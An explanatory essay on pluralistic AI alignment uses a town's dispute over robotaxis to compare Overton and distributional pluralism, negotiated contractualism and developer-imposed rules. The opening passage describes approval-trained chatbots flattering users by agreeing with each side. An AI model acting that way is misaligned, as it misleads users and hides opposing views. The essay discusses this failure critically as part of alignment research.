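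The chatbot could match the town's 60 to 30 split exactly and still fail, by telling every opponent that the taxis are bad and every supporter that they are good. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism can collapse this way within a single conversation, because models trained on approval tend to agree with the user. Overton pluralism avoids this if the model keeps presenting the other views when a user objects. None of the three kinds of pluralism is suited to factual questions. If a third of residents believe that Waymo's cars crash more than human drivers, the chatbot shouldn't say so a third of the time.

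*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate its standards, and that it should follow goals and principles they could agree on despite wanting different things. On a stricter version, developers must be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose a rule for the taxis would save each of 99 residents a minute a day but make it impossible for one blind man to cross his street safely. Most residents would vote for the rule, but he could reasonably reject it because the others would lose only a minute a day without it.

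People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree only miss out on the benefits of cooperating. For more dangerous systems, people may at least agree on minimum safety standards. They also argue that adding up everyone's preferences carries an even greater risk of conflict, unless people are willing to let a small group decide how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

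Negotiations are slow, and a chatbot can't hold one before each reply. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use quicker approximations of what people would agree to. This could work well for routine cases, such as whether to share a colleague's phone number. But it replaces people's agreement with a prediction of it, and the blind man would want to know the rule for his street before anyone assumed he accepted it.

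The harder objection is that majorities can endorse harmful norms. If 70% of a town thinks landlords should be free to turn away members of a religious minority, a distributionally pluralist chatbot will defend the practice in about seven replies out of ten. An Overton chatbot could leave the view out as unreasonable, but then somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. Negotiation gives members of the minority a chance to refuse, provided they are included in it and can walk away without serious loss. It does much less for those who have no vote, such as future people and animals, unless someone negotiates for them.

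Kazeev and Phan's floor would block some harmful norms even if the majority wanted them, but requiring lawfulness wouldn't help the tenants in a country where the discrimination was legal. Constitutions deal with a similar problem by giving individuals rights that an ordinary majority can't remove, and courts to enforce them. A developer could likewise forbid its model to help landlords discriminate. The tenants would then have some protection from their neighbours, but only while the company, which they didn't elect, kept the rule.
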